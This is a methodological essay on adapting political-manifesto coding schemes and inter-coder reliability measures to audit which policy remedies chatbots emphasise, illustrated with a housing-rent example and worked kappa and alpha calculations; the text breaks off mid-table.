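Suppose A and B propose the same five remedies for high rents: faster permits, denser building, lower taxes on developers, a cap on rent increases, and vouchers for poor tenants. A puts each in its own bullet. B writes this paragraph:

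"The government could speed up permits, allow denser building and cut taxes on developers. It could also cap rent increases. Vouchers would help poor tenants."

By the natural-sentence rule, A's answer has five units and B's has three.

| | A (bullets) | B (paragraph) | Either, counting remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More building (permits, density, taxes) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
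| Rent cap | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Vouchers | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The auditor would conclude that B gives more priority to rent caps and less to construction than the other model does, although both made exactly the same proposals. Collecting more answers would not fix this if B usually writes in paragraphs, because the error would go in the same direction each time.

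Formatting could also distort comparisons between responses from the same model. A request for "the main options" probably produces a bulleted list more often than "What would help?" does. An auditor who used sentences as the unit to compare responses to those two prompts might mistake a difference in layout for a difference in emphasis.

### Rules for cutting up a model's answer

An audit of remedies could reasonably start by ending a unit at each full stop and at the end of each bullet, then splitting any sentence that contains two remedies a government could adopt separately. "Speed up permits and allow denser building" is two units because a city could do either one alone. "Hire more planners to speed up permits" is one unit because hiring planners is the means of speeding up permits. These units are close to quasi-sentences, but coders should find it easier to agree on whether two remedies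 are separable than on whether a sentence contains one idea.

A sentence that explains a remedy or gives an example of it is a separate unit and gets that remedy's code. If half of a model's answer is about zoning, about half the units should be coded as zoning. Storing each unit's word count, as Benoit and colleagues did, also lets the auditor calculate salience by words.

**Headings and lists.** Manifesto coders skip headings, but Volkens lets them use a heading to choose between two possible codes for the text below it. When a chatbot names a remedy only in a bold heading, the auditor can attach the heading to the first unit beneath it, just as Benoit and colleagues attach the introduction of a list to its first bullet. The auditor can do the same with a bullet that only introduces sub-bullets. A heading that names a remedy and has no text below it is a unit, but the auditor should leave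 out a heading like "Short-term measures", which names no remedy.

**Restatements of the question.** Volkens tells coders to give a linking sentence the same code as the text around it. In the handbook's example, a party promises to defend farmers' interests, announces that it has several measures in mind, and then names one. All three sentences are coded as agriculture. In an audit, this rule would count a model's repetition of the auditor's question as part of the model's agenda. A sentence like "High rents are a serious problem in many cities" should instead get a separate code and stay out of the total. "Rents are high because too few homes are built" adds a cause, so the auditor should keep it under a code for diagnoses. Diagnoses will be common because one of the four wordings of the question asks why rents are so high.

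"The best policy depends on local conditions" would fit an answer to any of the 50 problems, so the auditor treats it as filler and leaves it out of the total. "Rent caps can discourage building" addresses a particular remedy, so it counts under rent caps, with a stance against. When a sentence gives both a benefit and a drawback of the same remedy, the coder should split it, or one side will be lost. Such pairs can pull a left-right score towards the centre.

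A model that writes "Some economists argue that rent caps discourage building" has raised the subject without endorsing the claim. By analogy with the Austrian rule for reality statements, coders could count the sentence towards salience but not position. But a model could then quote five critics of rent caps and no supporters and still be scored as neutral. It would be better to record the claim's direction, mark it as attributed, and calculate positions both with and without attributed claims.

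Coders need to record refusals by answer rather than by unit. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 200 requests and gives answers of 12 units to the other 180. If each refusal counted as one unit, refusals would make up 20 of 2,180 units, or 0.9 percent, even though the model refused 10 percent of the requests. If a model writes "I don't take political sides, but here are some options", the coder treats the opening words as filler and handles the rest as usual.

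Here is how the rules apply to a short invented answer:

| Text | Code | In the total? |
|---|---|---|
| High rents are a problem in many cities. | Restatement | No |
| **Build more homes.** Councils could approve permits faster | Faster permits, for | Yes |
| and allow taller buildings. | Denser building, for | Yes |
| **Rent caps.** These protect existing tenants, | Rent caps, for | Yes |
| but some economists argue that they discourage building. | Rent caps, against, attributed | Yes |
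| The right mix depends on local conditions. | General caveat | No |

Rent caps account for two of the four units in the total, or 50 percent. A coder who ignored the headings and counted every natural sentence would find four, one of them about rent caps, for a salience of 25 percent. The higher figure fairly describes how much of the policy content concerns rent caps, but it does not measure support, since one of the two units is criticism.

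If a language model does the splitting, the auditor should check that the pieces, put back together, match the original answer exactly. Nikolaev and Papay guaranteed this for one of their models by allowing it, at each step, only to copy the next bit of the text or insert a valid label.

### Choosing a unit size and checking it

Coding by sentence is reasonable when the categories are broad and the texts have a similar layout. It takes little work, and anyone can repeat it. An auditor studying specific remedies needs to code each claim or remedy separately, especially if one model uses more bullets than the other. For A and B, the auditor would code claims for the main comparison and also record, for each whole answer, whether the model refused and which remedies appeared at least once. Using smaller units doesn't produce more independent evidence, however, because units from the same answer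 tend to resemble one another.

Before anyone assigns codes, two people should separately divide the same 20 answers into units, then compare how many units they made and where they cut. Agreement on units needs its own test because the usual chance-corrected measures of agreement on codes assume both coders started with the same units.

The auditor should then recode a sample at a second unit size. Suppose a coder who hasn't seen the original codes recodes 20 answers from each model by sentence. In the claim-based coding, tighter rules for markets made up 24 of A's 240 policy units and 18 of B's 180, or 10 percent for each. A's answers are almost entirely one-claim bullets, so its figures don't change. B's 180 claims fit into 120 sentences, 17 of which are about market rules, so its share rises to 14 percent, 4 points above A's.

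In that case the auditor should report both results and look at the layout of B's answers before drawing any conclusion about its politics. The auditor could join the bullets in some of A's answers into ordinary paragraphs, without changing the remedies, and code them by sentence. If A's figure for market rules then rises too, layout probably caused the gap.

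## Designing the categories

After the text is split into pieces, the coder gives each piece a code from a list. A difference between two texts appears in the results only if the list has separate codes for it. The Manifesto Project and CAP wrote very different lists, and an auditor can borrow from both, though neither would work unchanged on chatbot answers.

### The Manifesto Project's 56 categories

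The Manifesto Project's standard list has 56 categories in seven domains: external relations, freedom and democracy, the political system, the economy, welfare and quality of life, the fabric of society, and social groups. Twenty-six of the categories form 13 pairs of opposites. The Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* defines the second half of most pairs very briefly. "Welfare State Limitation", for example, covers limits on social spending and is "otherwise as 504, but negative", where 504 is "Welfare State Expansion". The other 30 categories have no paired opposite. For example, there is a category for protecting the environment but none for opposing environmental protection.

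Each unit gets one code, except when a party discusses a European-level policy for its effect at home. That unit gets one code for Europe and another for the domestic policy.

Volkens gives coders several rules for choosing between two categories that both fit. "We want more social security for workers" could count as welfare expansion or as support for labour groups. Coders choose a specific policy over a social group, so the unit goes under welfare. Farmers are the exception, because everything about agriculture goes under agriculture, even a promise of tax incentives. Coders use two vague categories, one for a party's general competence to govern and one for general economic goals, only when nothing more specific fits. If these rules don't settle the choice, the coder has to decide what the unit is mainly about.

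A unit that fits no category stays "uncoded", though it may still have meaningful content. Volkens wants coders to use this option rarely. They should reread the definitions before leaving a unit uncoded, give linking sentences the code of the surrounding text, and review all the uncoded units at the end. By that standard, the 30 percent of Danish units without a category pointed to a serious problem.

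Some categories need a local definition. A "special foreign relationship" means former colonies for a British party and the rest of Scandinavia for a Swedish one. Coders also have to decide which minorities count as underprivileged in their country, and they record these definitions in a protocol, along with any other decision the handbook doesn't cover. Volkens also tells them to code what a statement says, not what they think it may lead to, a rule that would serve auditors well.

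### The US agendas codebook

The U.S. Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019) has 20 major topics and 220 subtopics, but no codes for support or opposition. Coders choose the single predominant policy area, ignoring both the group a policy is for and the instrument it uses.

Mental health care for veterans goes under mental illness instead of veterans' affairs. A change to the mortgage tax deduction goes under mortgages instead of taxation. There are exceptions here too, such as gun restrictions in Washington, D.C., which count as D.C. affairs.

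Each major topic has a "general" code and an "other" code. "Other" is for issues too rare to have their own subtopic. "General" is for broad items and for any item that covers two or more subtopics. A hearing on both water pollution and air pollution is therefore coded as general environment, and someone who looked only at the air pollution subtopic would miss it.

When an item is split evenly between two major topics, coders pick the one with the lower number. If a hearing gives equal weight to drinking water (701) and hydroelectricity (802), it goes under drinking water. The U.S. Policy Agendas Project calls this rule arbitrary and says coders rarely need it. It would be a poor rule for chatbot answers, which often mention several policies together, because every tie would favour the lower-numbered category. If 48 of a model's 2,400 units were ties between two remedies, the one listed first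 would gain 2 percentage points over the other. It is better to split the unit in two, or to count half of it toward each remedy.

Coders split terrorism among several topics because it cuts across them. They put airline security under air transport, attacks on crops under crop protection and the defence of nuclear plants under nuclear energy. They do this to keep the series consistent back to 1947, and it probably works, but it means nobody can find out how much attention Congress paid to terrorism by looking up one code.

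### What the counts leave out

Suppose a party promises to relax pollution limits so that factories can expand. The Manifesto Project has no category for opposing environmental protection, so a coder will probably put the promise under productivity or free enterprise. The party's score for the environment is then zero, the same as for a party that never mentions the subject. The category is missing because the scheme follows the theory that parties compete by emphasizing different issues. Leaving out a negative category does little harm for corruption, which no party supports in its manifesto, but a lot for environmental rules, which some parties openly oppose.

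An auditor would meet the same difficulty with rent caps. The category "Controlled Economy" includes control over rents, but it has no negative counterpart. A model that spent three paragraphs criticising rent caps might therefore score zero on it, the same as a model that didn't mention them.

A category can also be too broad, so that texts with the same count make different claims. Horn, Kevins and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Peeping at the Corpus* on two categories that researchers often use to measure support for the welfare state, "Equality: Positive" and "Welfare State Expansion". They took every unit that project coders had placed in these categories in 20 German manifestos, from five parties and four elections between 2002 and 2013. Two of the researchers then sorted the units into subcategories and set aside those that didn't belong. They did the same for the American Democrats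 and Republicans in 2004, 2008 and 2012.

| Content of German units coded as "Equality: Positive" | Average share |
|---|---|
| Income and wealth | 33.6% |
| Inclusion and anti-discrimination | 24.3% |
| Social mobility and equal chances | 10.4% |
| Equality or social justice in general | 5.1% |
| Other specific causes, such as "climate justice" | 11.7% |
| Miscoded | 14.8% |

The mixture varied widely by party. Income and wealth accounted for 45.6 percent of equality units for Die Linke, the party furthest to the left, but only 7.8 percent for the liberal FDP. If each party gave equality a tenth of its manifesto, economic equality would take up 4.6 percent of Die Linke's and 0.8 percent of the FDP's. The Greens are perhaps the best warning against relying on the overall equality score. It made them look more egalitarian than the Social Democrats, but only 27 percent of their equality units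 were about economic equality, compared with 40 percent for the Social Democrats.

The welfare category did better. It includes calls to maintain social services as well as to expand them, so Horn and colleagues expected many parties to defend existing services. Only 7.7 percent of the German units did that, while 76.1 percent called for expansion and 11.7 percent criticised the current situation. Coders had misplaced the other 4.5 percent.

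Wording caused some of the mistakes. In 2002 the FDP proposed a *Bürgergeld*, literally "citizens' money", and a coder took it for a new benefit when it was a harsh cut. Coders also read some proposals for more private provision in health care as welfare expansion. The rule to code a statement's content doesn't help a coder who doesn't know what the policy's name refers to. An auditor could add a short glossary of policy names to the protocol.

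In the American manifestos, 24 percent of the Republicans' equality units were miscoded, compared with 4 percent of the Democrats'. One of the miscoded units was a sentence about protecting prisoners from cruel treatment by other inmates. The German centre-right parties also had higher miscoding rates than the parties on the left. But the errors made up only a little over 1 percent of each German party's whole manifesto, so the higher rates on the right partly reflect how little those parties wrote about equality.

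Horn and colleagues conclude that both categories are valid and that researchers should subdivide them rather than simplify the whole scheme, as some critics want. Subdividing is clearly better for an audit of remedies. The evidence for the categories' validity is less complete. Horn and colleagues checked only units already in the two categories, so they can't tell how many statements about equality or welfare coders had put in other categories. The miscoding rates also depend on the judgement of two experts who discussed doubtful cases with each other.

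### Four codes for each unit

CAP records a topic without a direction, while the Manifesto Project builds direction into its topic categories. An auditor can avoid both problems by giving each unit four separate codes.

**Topic** is the remedy that the unit is about, such as rent caps or housing vouchers. Both projects give policies priority over the groups they are meant to help, and an auditor can do the same, so "housing vouchers for nurses" counts as vouchers. CAP codes by subject rather than by instrument, so its coders would file rent caps, vouchers and a tax credit for tenants under housing. An auditor who wants to compare remedies should reverse that rule and code by instrument.

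**Stance** is coded as for, against or neither. Coding it separately lets the auditor record both support for and opposition to any remedy, without guessing in advance which remedies will be controversial.

**Speaker** records whether the model is speaking in its own voice or attributing a view to someone else. It replaces the "attributed" mark in the coded answer about high rents.

**Form** is what the unit does with the remedy. It may be a recommendation, an option in a list, an explanation, a caveat or a diagnosis of the problem. Refusal is also a form, but it applies to the whole answer. Separating options from recommendations matters because one of the audit's four wordings is a request for "the main options", and a model that lists rent caps hasn't necessarily recommended them. The auditor can count such a unit as "for", then check whether the comparison between A and B changes when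 the listed options are excluded.

Researchers who code political texts have separated these things before. The manifesto dataset from AUTNES, the Austrian election study discussed earlier, has separate entries for who takes a position, whether they support or reject something, and what it is. The "who" is usually the party, but it can be someone the manifesto cites. Koopmans, Statham and colleagues, in *Codebook for the Content Analysis of Political Claims-Making*, break a claim into five parts: who makes it, by what action, to whom, what should be done and who would be affected. Parts can be missing, as when an unknown person sets fire to an asylum centre. Dolezal, Ennser-Jedenastik and colleagues, in *Beyond salience and position-taking*, add codes for attacks on rivals, references to a party's record, and pledges, which a list of issues leaves out.

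Recent audits of language models have started to make similar distinctions, though usually for whole answers. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which tested models on issues in the Swedish election, uses five labels for stance and a sixth for refusal. *Clash of Languages* (2026) scores hedging separately, from 1 (a direct argument) to 5 (so qualified that its position is hard to find). A single hedging score combines opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats. "Rent caps can discourage building" and "The right mix depends on local conditions" would both raise it, although only the first is about a remedy.

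Refusals are harder to define. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) counts a model as refusing if it describes both sides of an issue without endorsing either, because the study is about the views a model gives as its own. "I think both sides have real merit" counts as taking a position. That rule seems right for a study of opinions, but in an audit of remedies it would exclude much of the material, since an answer can set out six policies in detail without endorsing any. An audit of remedies should therefore count a response as a refusal only when the model gives no substantive answer.

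Figures from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) show why auditors should count refusals separately. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90 and 91 percent for even-handedness, and both volunteered opposing perspectives in 37 percent of cases when a user asked for one side. But GPT-5.5 refused 1 percent of requests and Gemini refused 8 percent. A single score combining the three measures would not show whether a difference between the models came from slant, caution or style.

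Giving each unit four separate codes keeps the lists of categories short. If high rents have ten possible remedies, a single list with every combination of remedy, three stances, two speakers and five forms would need 300 categories, while four separate lists would need only 20 entries in total. The coder can still make a mistake on each of the four choices, and if the auditor can use only two codes, topic and stance are the ones to keep.

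### Issues the old lists lack

The Manifesto Project's list has no category for AI regulation. The nearest is "Market Regulation", which covers rules that make private enterprise work better, action against monopolies, and protection for consumers and small businesses. A coder could put "Test powerful AI models before release" there, but it would share a category with promises to break up supermarket chains. A ban on face recognition by the police would probably go under freedom and human rights.

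"Technology and Infrastructure" is an even more awkward fit. It covers training as well as research and technological development, so "Spend more on AI research" and "Retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI" would both go there. A model that argues for speeding up AI could therefore get the same score as one that mainly expresses concern for the people AI harms.

Coders for the Comparative Agendas Project would have the same problem with AI as with terrorism. Because they code by predominant policy area, they would put retraining under employment, disputes over training data under copyright, and autonomous weapons under defence. Each choice is sensible, but together they make material about AI hard to find.

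An auditor can keep these topic codes and add a yes-or-no tag for AI to any unit that mentions it. The auditor can then find AI policy under any topic, including in an answer about youth unemployment. The remedy code shows whether the model proposes safety tests, subsidies or retraining. Other issues that cut across topics, such as climate change, could have their own tags.

### Fixed lists and lists drawn from the outputs

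Both projects wrote their categories before coding a new text. An auditor could instead let a computer group the models' answers by similarity and use the groups as categories. That avoids forcing the answers into a list made for political parties, and it may reveal remedies the auditor had not thought of.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, did this for the values that Anthropic's Claude expresses in real conversations. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on more than facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each conversation with short phrases such as "personal agency". This produced 3,307 different values. The researchers grouped these by computer into 266 clusters, then 26, then five, and edited the names by hand.

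The result differed from the usual lists of human values. Practical and epistemic values (those about knowledge and reasoning) made up more than half of all mentions, and few of the established lists that Huang and colleagues examined had a place for a value like "logical coherence". A study that started from one of those lists could easily have missed it. Still, every value in the two best-known lists seemed to have a counterpart in the new one, so the older categories were useful, though incomplete.

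Human reviewers agreed in 98.8 percent of cases that the extracted values fitted the conversation. This supports the labels, but it is much weaker evidence for the categories, because many other labels might have fitted equally well, and a different grouping could have produced a different top five. Huang and colleagues also point out that a Claude model may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's answers. "Helpfulness" was the most common value, at 23.4 percent of conversations, although an assistant would be expected to show it often.

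Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, worked with material closer to that of a policy audit. They prompted six models, using different assigned personas, to respond to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, and collected about 70,000 open-ended answers. For each proposition, they separated the answers in favour from those against, split them into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They called a group a "trope" if it gave a reason for the stance. One of the 584 tropes was that a just society ensures equal opportunities for all.

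When the models had to choose from fixed options, left-wing and right-wing personas often gave very different answers, but their reasons overlapped more. On propositions about social values, 32 tropes appeared under far-left, far-right and mainstream personas alike. Wright and colleagues grouped supporting and opposing answers separately, so a shared trope means that different personas sometimes took the same side of a proposition and gave the same reason for it. A questionnaire score would not have shown these shared reasons.

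The method is much less suitable for measuring salience. Wright and colleagues dropped groups with fewer than ten sentences, very large groups and sentences that resembled nothing else, which removed 95 percent of the original 570,000 sentences. That is reasonable in a search for recurring arguments, but an auditor who did it would lose most of the sentences needed to calculate percentages, along with any remedy that a model mentioned only a few times. Wright and colleagues also warn that the groups are sensitive to the algorithm's settings.

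A more basic problem with relying on the outputs alone is that the results cannot show what both models omit. If neither A nor B ever mentions rent caps, no group of sentences about rent caps will form. Only a list from another source can include a remedy that both models left out. This seems decisive for an audit of agendas, so the main list should be a fixed one.

The auditor can still use the models' outputs to improve the category list before the comparison begins. *IssueBench* did something similar, drawing its issues from real conversations and then using the same ones for every model. For A and B, the auditor could start with remedies from the manifestos of parties on the left and right, add an "other" code, and try the list on 20 answers from each model that will not be part of the final sample. If several units under "other" propose the same remedy, that remedy gets its own category.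 The trial has to include both models' answers, because a list refined on A's answers alone would leave more of B's remedies under "other". The list then stays fixed until the comparison is finished.

### One answer under three schemes

Here is an invented answer to a question about hospital waiting times:

"The government should hire more nurses and pay private clinics to treat people on the waiting list. Some economists favour a small fee for each visit, but fees can deter people who are seriously ill."

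A coder for the Comparative Agendas Project (CAP) would give the whole answer one code. The project's cross-national *CAP Codebook* puts waiting lists under medical facilities, a subtopic of health. That code is accurate, but the auditor already knew the topic from the question.

The other two schemes divide the answer into four units:

| Unit | Likely Manifesto Project category | Four-part coding |
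|---|---|---|
| Hire more nurses | Welfare State Expansion | More staff, for, own voice, recommendation |
| Pay private clinics | Welfare State Expansion | Private provision, for, own voice, recommendation |
| Some economists favour a fee | Welfare State Limitation | Patient fees, for, reported, option |
| Fees can deter the seriously ill | Welfare State Expansion | Patient fees, against, own voice, caveat |

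Under the Manifesto Project's scheme, 75 percent of the answer favours a larger welfare state and 25 percent a smaller one. Some of these codes are debatable. A coder might put the private clinics under free enterprise, or leave the last unit uncoded because it criticises fees without asking for more public provision. Even if every coder agreed on the codes, an answer that proposed more nurses, more beds and a bigger health budget, then mentioned that some economists favour fees, would also score 75 and 25. Comparing the scores would not reveal that only the first answer included private clinics.

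The four-part coding keeps them. It also shows that patient fees take up half the answer, although the model never supports them in its own voice. The auditor can still record the Manifesto Project category next to the four codes to allow a rough comparison with what parties write about health.

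## Measuring and reducing disagreement between coders

In that answer about hospital waiting times, one careful coder might put "pay private clinics" under welfare expansion and another might put it under free enterprise, and each could defend the choice from the handbook. An auditor has to measure how often this happens, because a gap between models A and B that appears in only one coder's results is weak evidence that the models differ.

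### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Benoit ranks three tests by strength. In the weakest, for stability, the same coder codes the same text twice and the researcher looks for changes. In the next, for reproducibility, two or more coders work separately from the same instructions. The strongest, for accuracy, compares a coder's work with a standard that the researcher treats as correct, such as a master coding.

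A coder can pass the first two tests and still be useless. Benoit gives the example of a procedure that puts every unit under "Economic Growth: Positive", which produces the same result every time, whoever carries it out. Stability is especially easy to achieve with language models. If an auditor sets a model's temperature (how much chance enters its choice of words) to zero, it will mostly repeat its codes, including the wrong ones.

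A coder's accuracy score depends on the official answers used as the standard. In the New Zealand passage that Benoit uses for teaching, the project's official answer puts support for full employment under "Economic Goals", but puts the refusal to accept unemployment in the next sentence under "Labour Groups: Positive". Giving both the same code would be just as reasonable. A coder who departs from the official answer may have made a mistake or read the passage in another reasonable way, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

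### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two people read 100 units and decide whether each one takes a side on a policy.

| | Second coder: takes a side | Second coder: takes no side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: takes a side | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First coder: takes no side | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

**Percent agreement** is the share of units that both coders gave the same code, here 90 percent. Nearly all of that agreement comes from units that neither coder thought took a side. Of the 15 units that at least one coder marked as taking a side, the two agreed on only five.

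**Cohen's kappa** allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance. Each of these coders marks 10 percent of units as taking a side. If they did so at random, they would both choose "takes a side" for 1 percent of units (0.1 × 0.1) and both choose "takes no side" for 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82 percent without reading a word. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

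(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

**Krippendorff's alpha** compares the coders' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The coders disagreed on 10 percent of units. The chance figure comes from pooling all 200 codes, of which 20 are "takes a side" and 180 are not. Two codes drawn at random from that pool would differ 18.1 percent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 10 ÷ 18.1, or 0.45. With two coders and many units, alpha and kappa are usually almost the same, but alpha also works with several coders, missing data, and ordered scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

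Both statistics depend on how common each code is. If the two coders had agreed on 45 units that took a side and 45 that didn't, and had split the other ten evenly as before, percent agreement would still be 90 but kappa would be 0.80. Some methodologists consider this unfair because trained coders don't guess at random and shouldn't lose credit as if they did. The objection has some force when most units are easy. But an auditor who wants to know how often a model takes sides cares mostly about the 15 units that at least one coder marked as taking a side, and a kappa of 0.44 reflects the disagreement about those units better than 90 percent agreement does. It seems best to publish the whole table so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

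Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.8 as the mark of reliable coding. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) write that researchers commonly improve their coding until agreement passes some arbitrary threshold, settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, and then ignore them. The paper shows that this can severely bias the results, because agreement statistics, except at the extremes, are unrelated to what researchers usually want to know, such as the proportion of documents in each category. In the table above, the share of units that take a side is 5 percent if every dispute is settled one way and 15 percent if every dispute is settled the other way.

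### Testing the manifesto coders

Nearly every manifesto in the Manifesto Project's dataset was coded only once, by one person, so the dataset can't show how far a second coder would have agreed. *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos* (Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit, 2011) reports an experiment that tested this. Trained coders worked online on extracts from a British and a New Zealand manifesto, both of which the project had used in its instructions and had a master coding for. The coders received the text already divided into units, so they could disagree only about codes.

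| | British text | New Zealand text |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | 17 | 12 |
| Units | 107 | 72 |
| Median kappa between coder and master | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Average share of units coded as in the master | 47% | 60% |

*Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026) recalculated the percentages in the last row from the released codes. They are close to the kappas because two people choosing at random from 56 categories rarely agree, so kappa's correction for chance agreement is small.

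On the British text, then, the average coder disagreed with the master more often than not. Coders were particularly likely to misuse "Political Authority: Positive", which also helped push the Greek leaders' speeches to the right. Mikhaylov and colleagues estimated a misclassification matrix, which analysts can use to work out how such mistakes affect a party's totals. They called misclassification "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler scheme.

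The test may not represent normal coding. The coders were volunteers doing an online exercise and may have taken less care than they would over paid work. On the other hand, the extracts came from the handbook's own teaching material, and the coders did not have to divide the text themselves, as they would in normal work. Two short extracts are limited evidence for judging thousands of manifestos, but 47 percent is low enough that the coding of individual units would look unreliable even if bad luck had lowered the result considerably.

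### Why the project's own figure looked better

The project published a reliability figure for its coders. According to Benoit, it was the correlation between the category percentages a coder obtained on the training text and those in Volkens's master coding. A coder can score very well on this measure while miscoding many individual units.

Suppose the master coding has 30 units under "Market Regulation", 20 under "Controlled Economy" and 10 under "Welfare State Expansion". A trainee codes 10 of the market regulation units as "Controlled Economy" and 10 of the controlled economy units as "Market Regulation". The trainee's totals are also 30, 20 and 10, so the correlation is 1, even though the trainee has miscoded 20 of the 60 units.

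The trainee's errors cancelled out in the totals only because of the mix of topics in the training text. The trainee misreads a third of market units and half of controlled-economy units. In a manifesto with 48 market units and 12 controlled-economy units, the same error rates would produce 22 controlled-economy units instead of 12. The correlation has another weakness. Most of the 56 categories are empty or nearly empty in any short text, so a coder who gets the few large ones roughly right will score well.

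### The replies

The project's defenders argued that critics had judged the data by the wrong standard. McDonald and Budge (2014), in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, point out that the estimates have proved robust and valid in many kinds of research. They accept that all estimates carry some error, but argue that one of the two existing assessments of random error greatly overstated the data's reliability and the other understated it. Their method extends classical test theory, in which each score is a true value plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values.

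On that definition, reliability depends on how much the true scores vary as well as on the size of the coding error. In a hypothetical case where parties' true left-right scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and coding error has one of 8, reliability is 20² ÷ (20² + 8²), or 0.86, which is adequate for comparing communists with conservatives. If the true scores of several language models have a standard deviation of only 4, the same coding error gives a reliability of 0.20, and most of the apparent differences between models are noise.

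The dispute seems to arise mainly because the two sides assessed different things. Mikhaylov and colleagues showed that the codes of individual units are often wrong, while McDonald and Budge defended estimates built from hundreds of units across very different parties. Both can be right, but the defence should give an auditor little reassurance, because the models being compared may differ far less than parties do.

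Onawa Lacewell and Annika Werner, who worked on the project's coder training, sought a solution in better training rather than fewer categories. The coding of more recent manifestos still shows signs of inconsistency. Li and Fang drew a sample of 150,000 units from manifestos issued between 2018 and 2025 and found 590 cases in which identical text appeared more than once in the same manifesto. In 161 of those cases (27 percent), the repeated text had received different codes. Some of these differences are legitimate, since coders may use the surrounding text to interpret a vague sentence. The sample also over-represents rare categories, which are probably harder to code. Even so, 27 percent is high given that the wording was identical and the same person usually did the coding.

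### How the US agendas coders train

The U.S. Policy Agendas Project puts more effort into agreement before and during coding. New coders practise on already coded items until they match the existing codes about 95 percent of the time on major topics and 75 percent on subtopics. For most datasets, two people then code each item independently. If they disagree, they debate the right code, and if they can't reach a consensus, a third coder breaks the tie.

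Chance accounts for little of these percentages. With 20 major topics of equal size, random coders would agree 5 percent of the time, so 95 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.95. The targets are far above what the manifesto coders achieved, but the comparison favors the agendas project. Its coders classify whole hearings or laws, which usually have an obvious main subject. Also, 95 percent is the level trainees must reach in practice coding, and agreement on new material may be lower.

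Training coders to reproduce earlier codes is a good way to keep a series consistent from 1947 to the present, but it also passes on any old mistakes. An auditor with no earlier data has to create the training set first, and should let trainees challenge it. The auditor can usefully ask trainees to explain every departure from the master coding, either by finding their own mistake or by arguing that the master coding is wrong. Some of those arguments will be correct, and will expose a bad rule before it affects the real data.

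Once two coders have discussed their codes, those codes are no longer independent, and one coder may have prevailed through confidence or seniority. The auditor should therefore calculate agreement from the codes they gave before the discussion. Unless the auditor keeps all three codes, a third coder's tie-break also hides a real dispute behind a single code, which is the step that Grimmer and colleagues warn about.

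### When coders know who wrote the text

Random coding errors partly cancel out over hundreds of units, but a prejudice that coders share about the author doesn't. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer tested for such prejudice in an experiment published in 2018. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos, removed anything that identified the party, and gave them to ten coders with party labels attached at random. Some statements had no label. One coder could therefore see a sentence attributed to the Greens while another saw it attributed to the FPÖ, a radical-right party.

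Coders were more likely to read a statement as favouring immigration if it carried the Greens' label, and more likely to read it as opposing immigration if it carried the FPÖ's. The labels of the two centrist parties had no effect. It is rational to use what one knows about a party to interpret an ambiguous sentence, but the researcher wants to measure the party's position from its text. Coders who fill the gaps with the party's reputation will shift the measured position toward that reputation.

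*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) repeated the experiment with language models as coders. A model can read the same sentence again with no memory of the first time, so each one coded all 200 statements under all five conditions, for 1,000 codes per model. Party labels also influenced the models' codes, including the labels of the centrist parties, which had not influenced the human coders.

In an audit, the name of the model or its developer can bias coders as a party label can. Coders who have read that one company's chatbot is "woke" and another's is "based" may see what they expect in an answer that merely lists options for housing policy. Auditors can easily avoid this by hiding the name, since coders don't need it.

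### Many coders instead of a few experts

Another approach is to average the judgements of many people with no special training. Benoit and another group of colleagues tried this in 2016 with 18 British manifestos from six elections. According to Bit by Bit's *Crowd-coding of political manifestos*, part of a textbook on digital social research, the researchers split the manifestos into sentences and paid workers on online job platforms to say whether each sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither. Workers then rated economic sentences on a scale from left to right and social ones from liberal to conservative.

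About 1,500 crowd workers supplied 200,000 ratings, roughly five per sentence. A statistical model combined the ratings, adjusting for each rater's habits and each sentence's difficulty. Political scientists also coded the same manifestos. Individual crowd workers varied more than the experts did, but the two groups' combined ratings produced very close positions. Crowd coding was also cheaper and faster than expert coding, and other researchers could repeat it.

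The experiment supports the case for a simpler scheme, since the crowd didn't have to tell 56 categories apart. Crowd coding probably wouldn't work as well for an audit with dozens of remedies unless the task were split into smaller questions. Averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If most of the crowd misunderstands "citizens' money" as one German coder did, averaging five ratings won't correct the error.

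### Language models as coders

An auditor with 4,800 units and four codes for each will want to give all the coding to a language model. How well that works depends heavily on the categories.

Models code broad topics about as reliably as people do. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, had three people and GPT-4o sort about 400 speeches from the Croatian parliament into CAP's 21 major topics and an "other" category. Alpha ranged from 0.59 to 0.68 between pairs of human coders, and from 0.60 to 0.64 between GPT-4o and the human coders. The researchers concluded that the model was as reliable as a person. That is fair for this task, but an alpha near 0.6 isn't high, and the model and the people may still make different kinds of mistakes.

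The Manifesto Project's 56 categories are much harder. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) tested small open models on a longer version of the scheme with 142 categories, and the best weighted F1 score was 0.21 out of 1. Training one model on about 8,000 hand-coded units raised its score from 0.15 to 0.38. Li and Fang tested newer, larger models on the 56 main categories, using manifestos in 32 languages. They gave each model the category titles, some rules for choosing between them and eight examples.

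| Model | Exact category | Correct domain (one of seven) |
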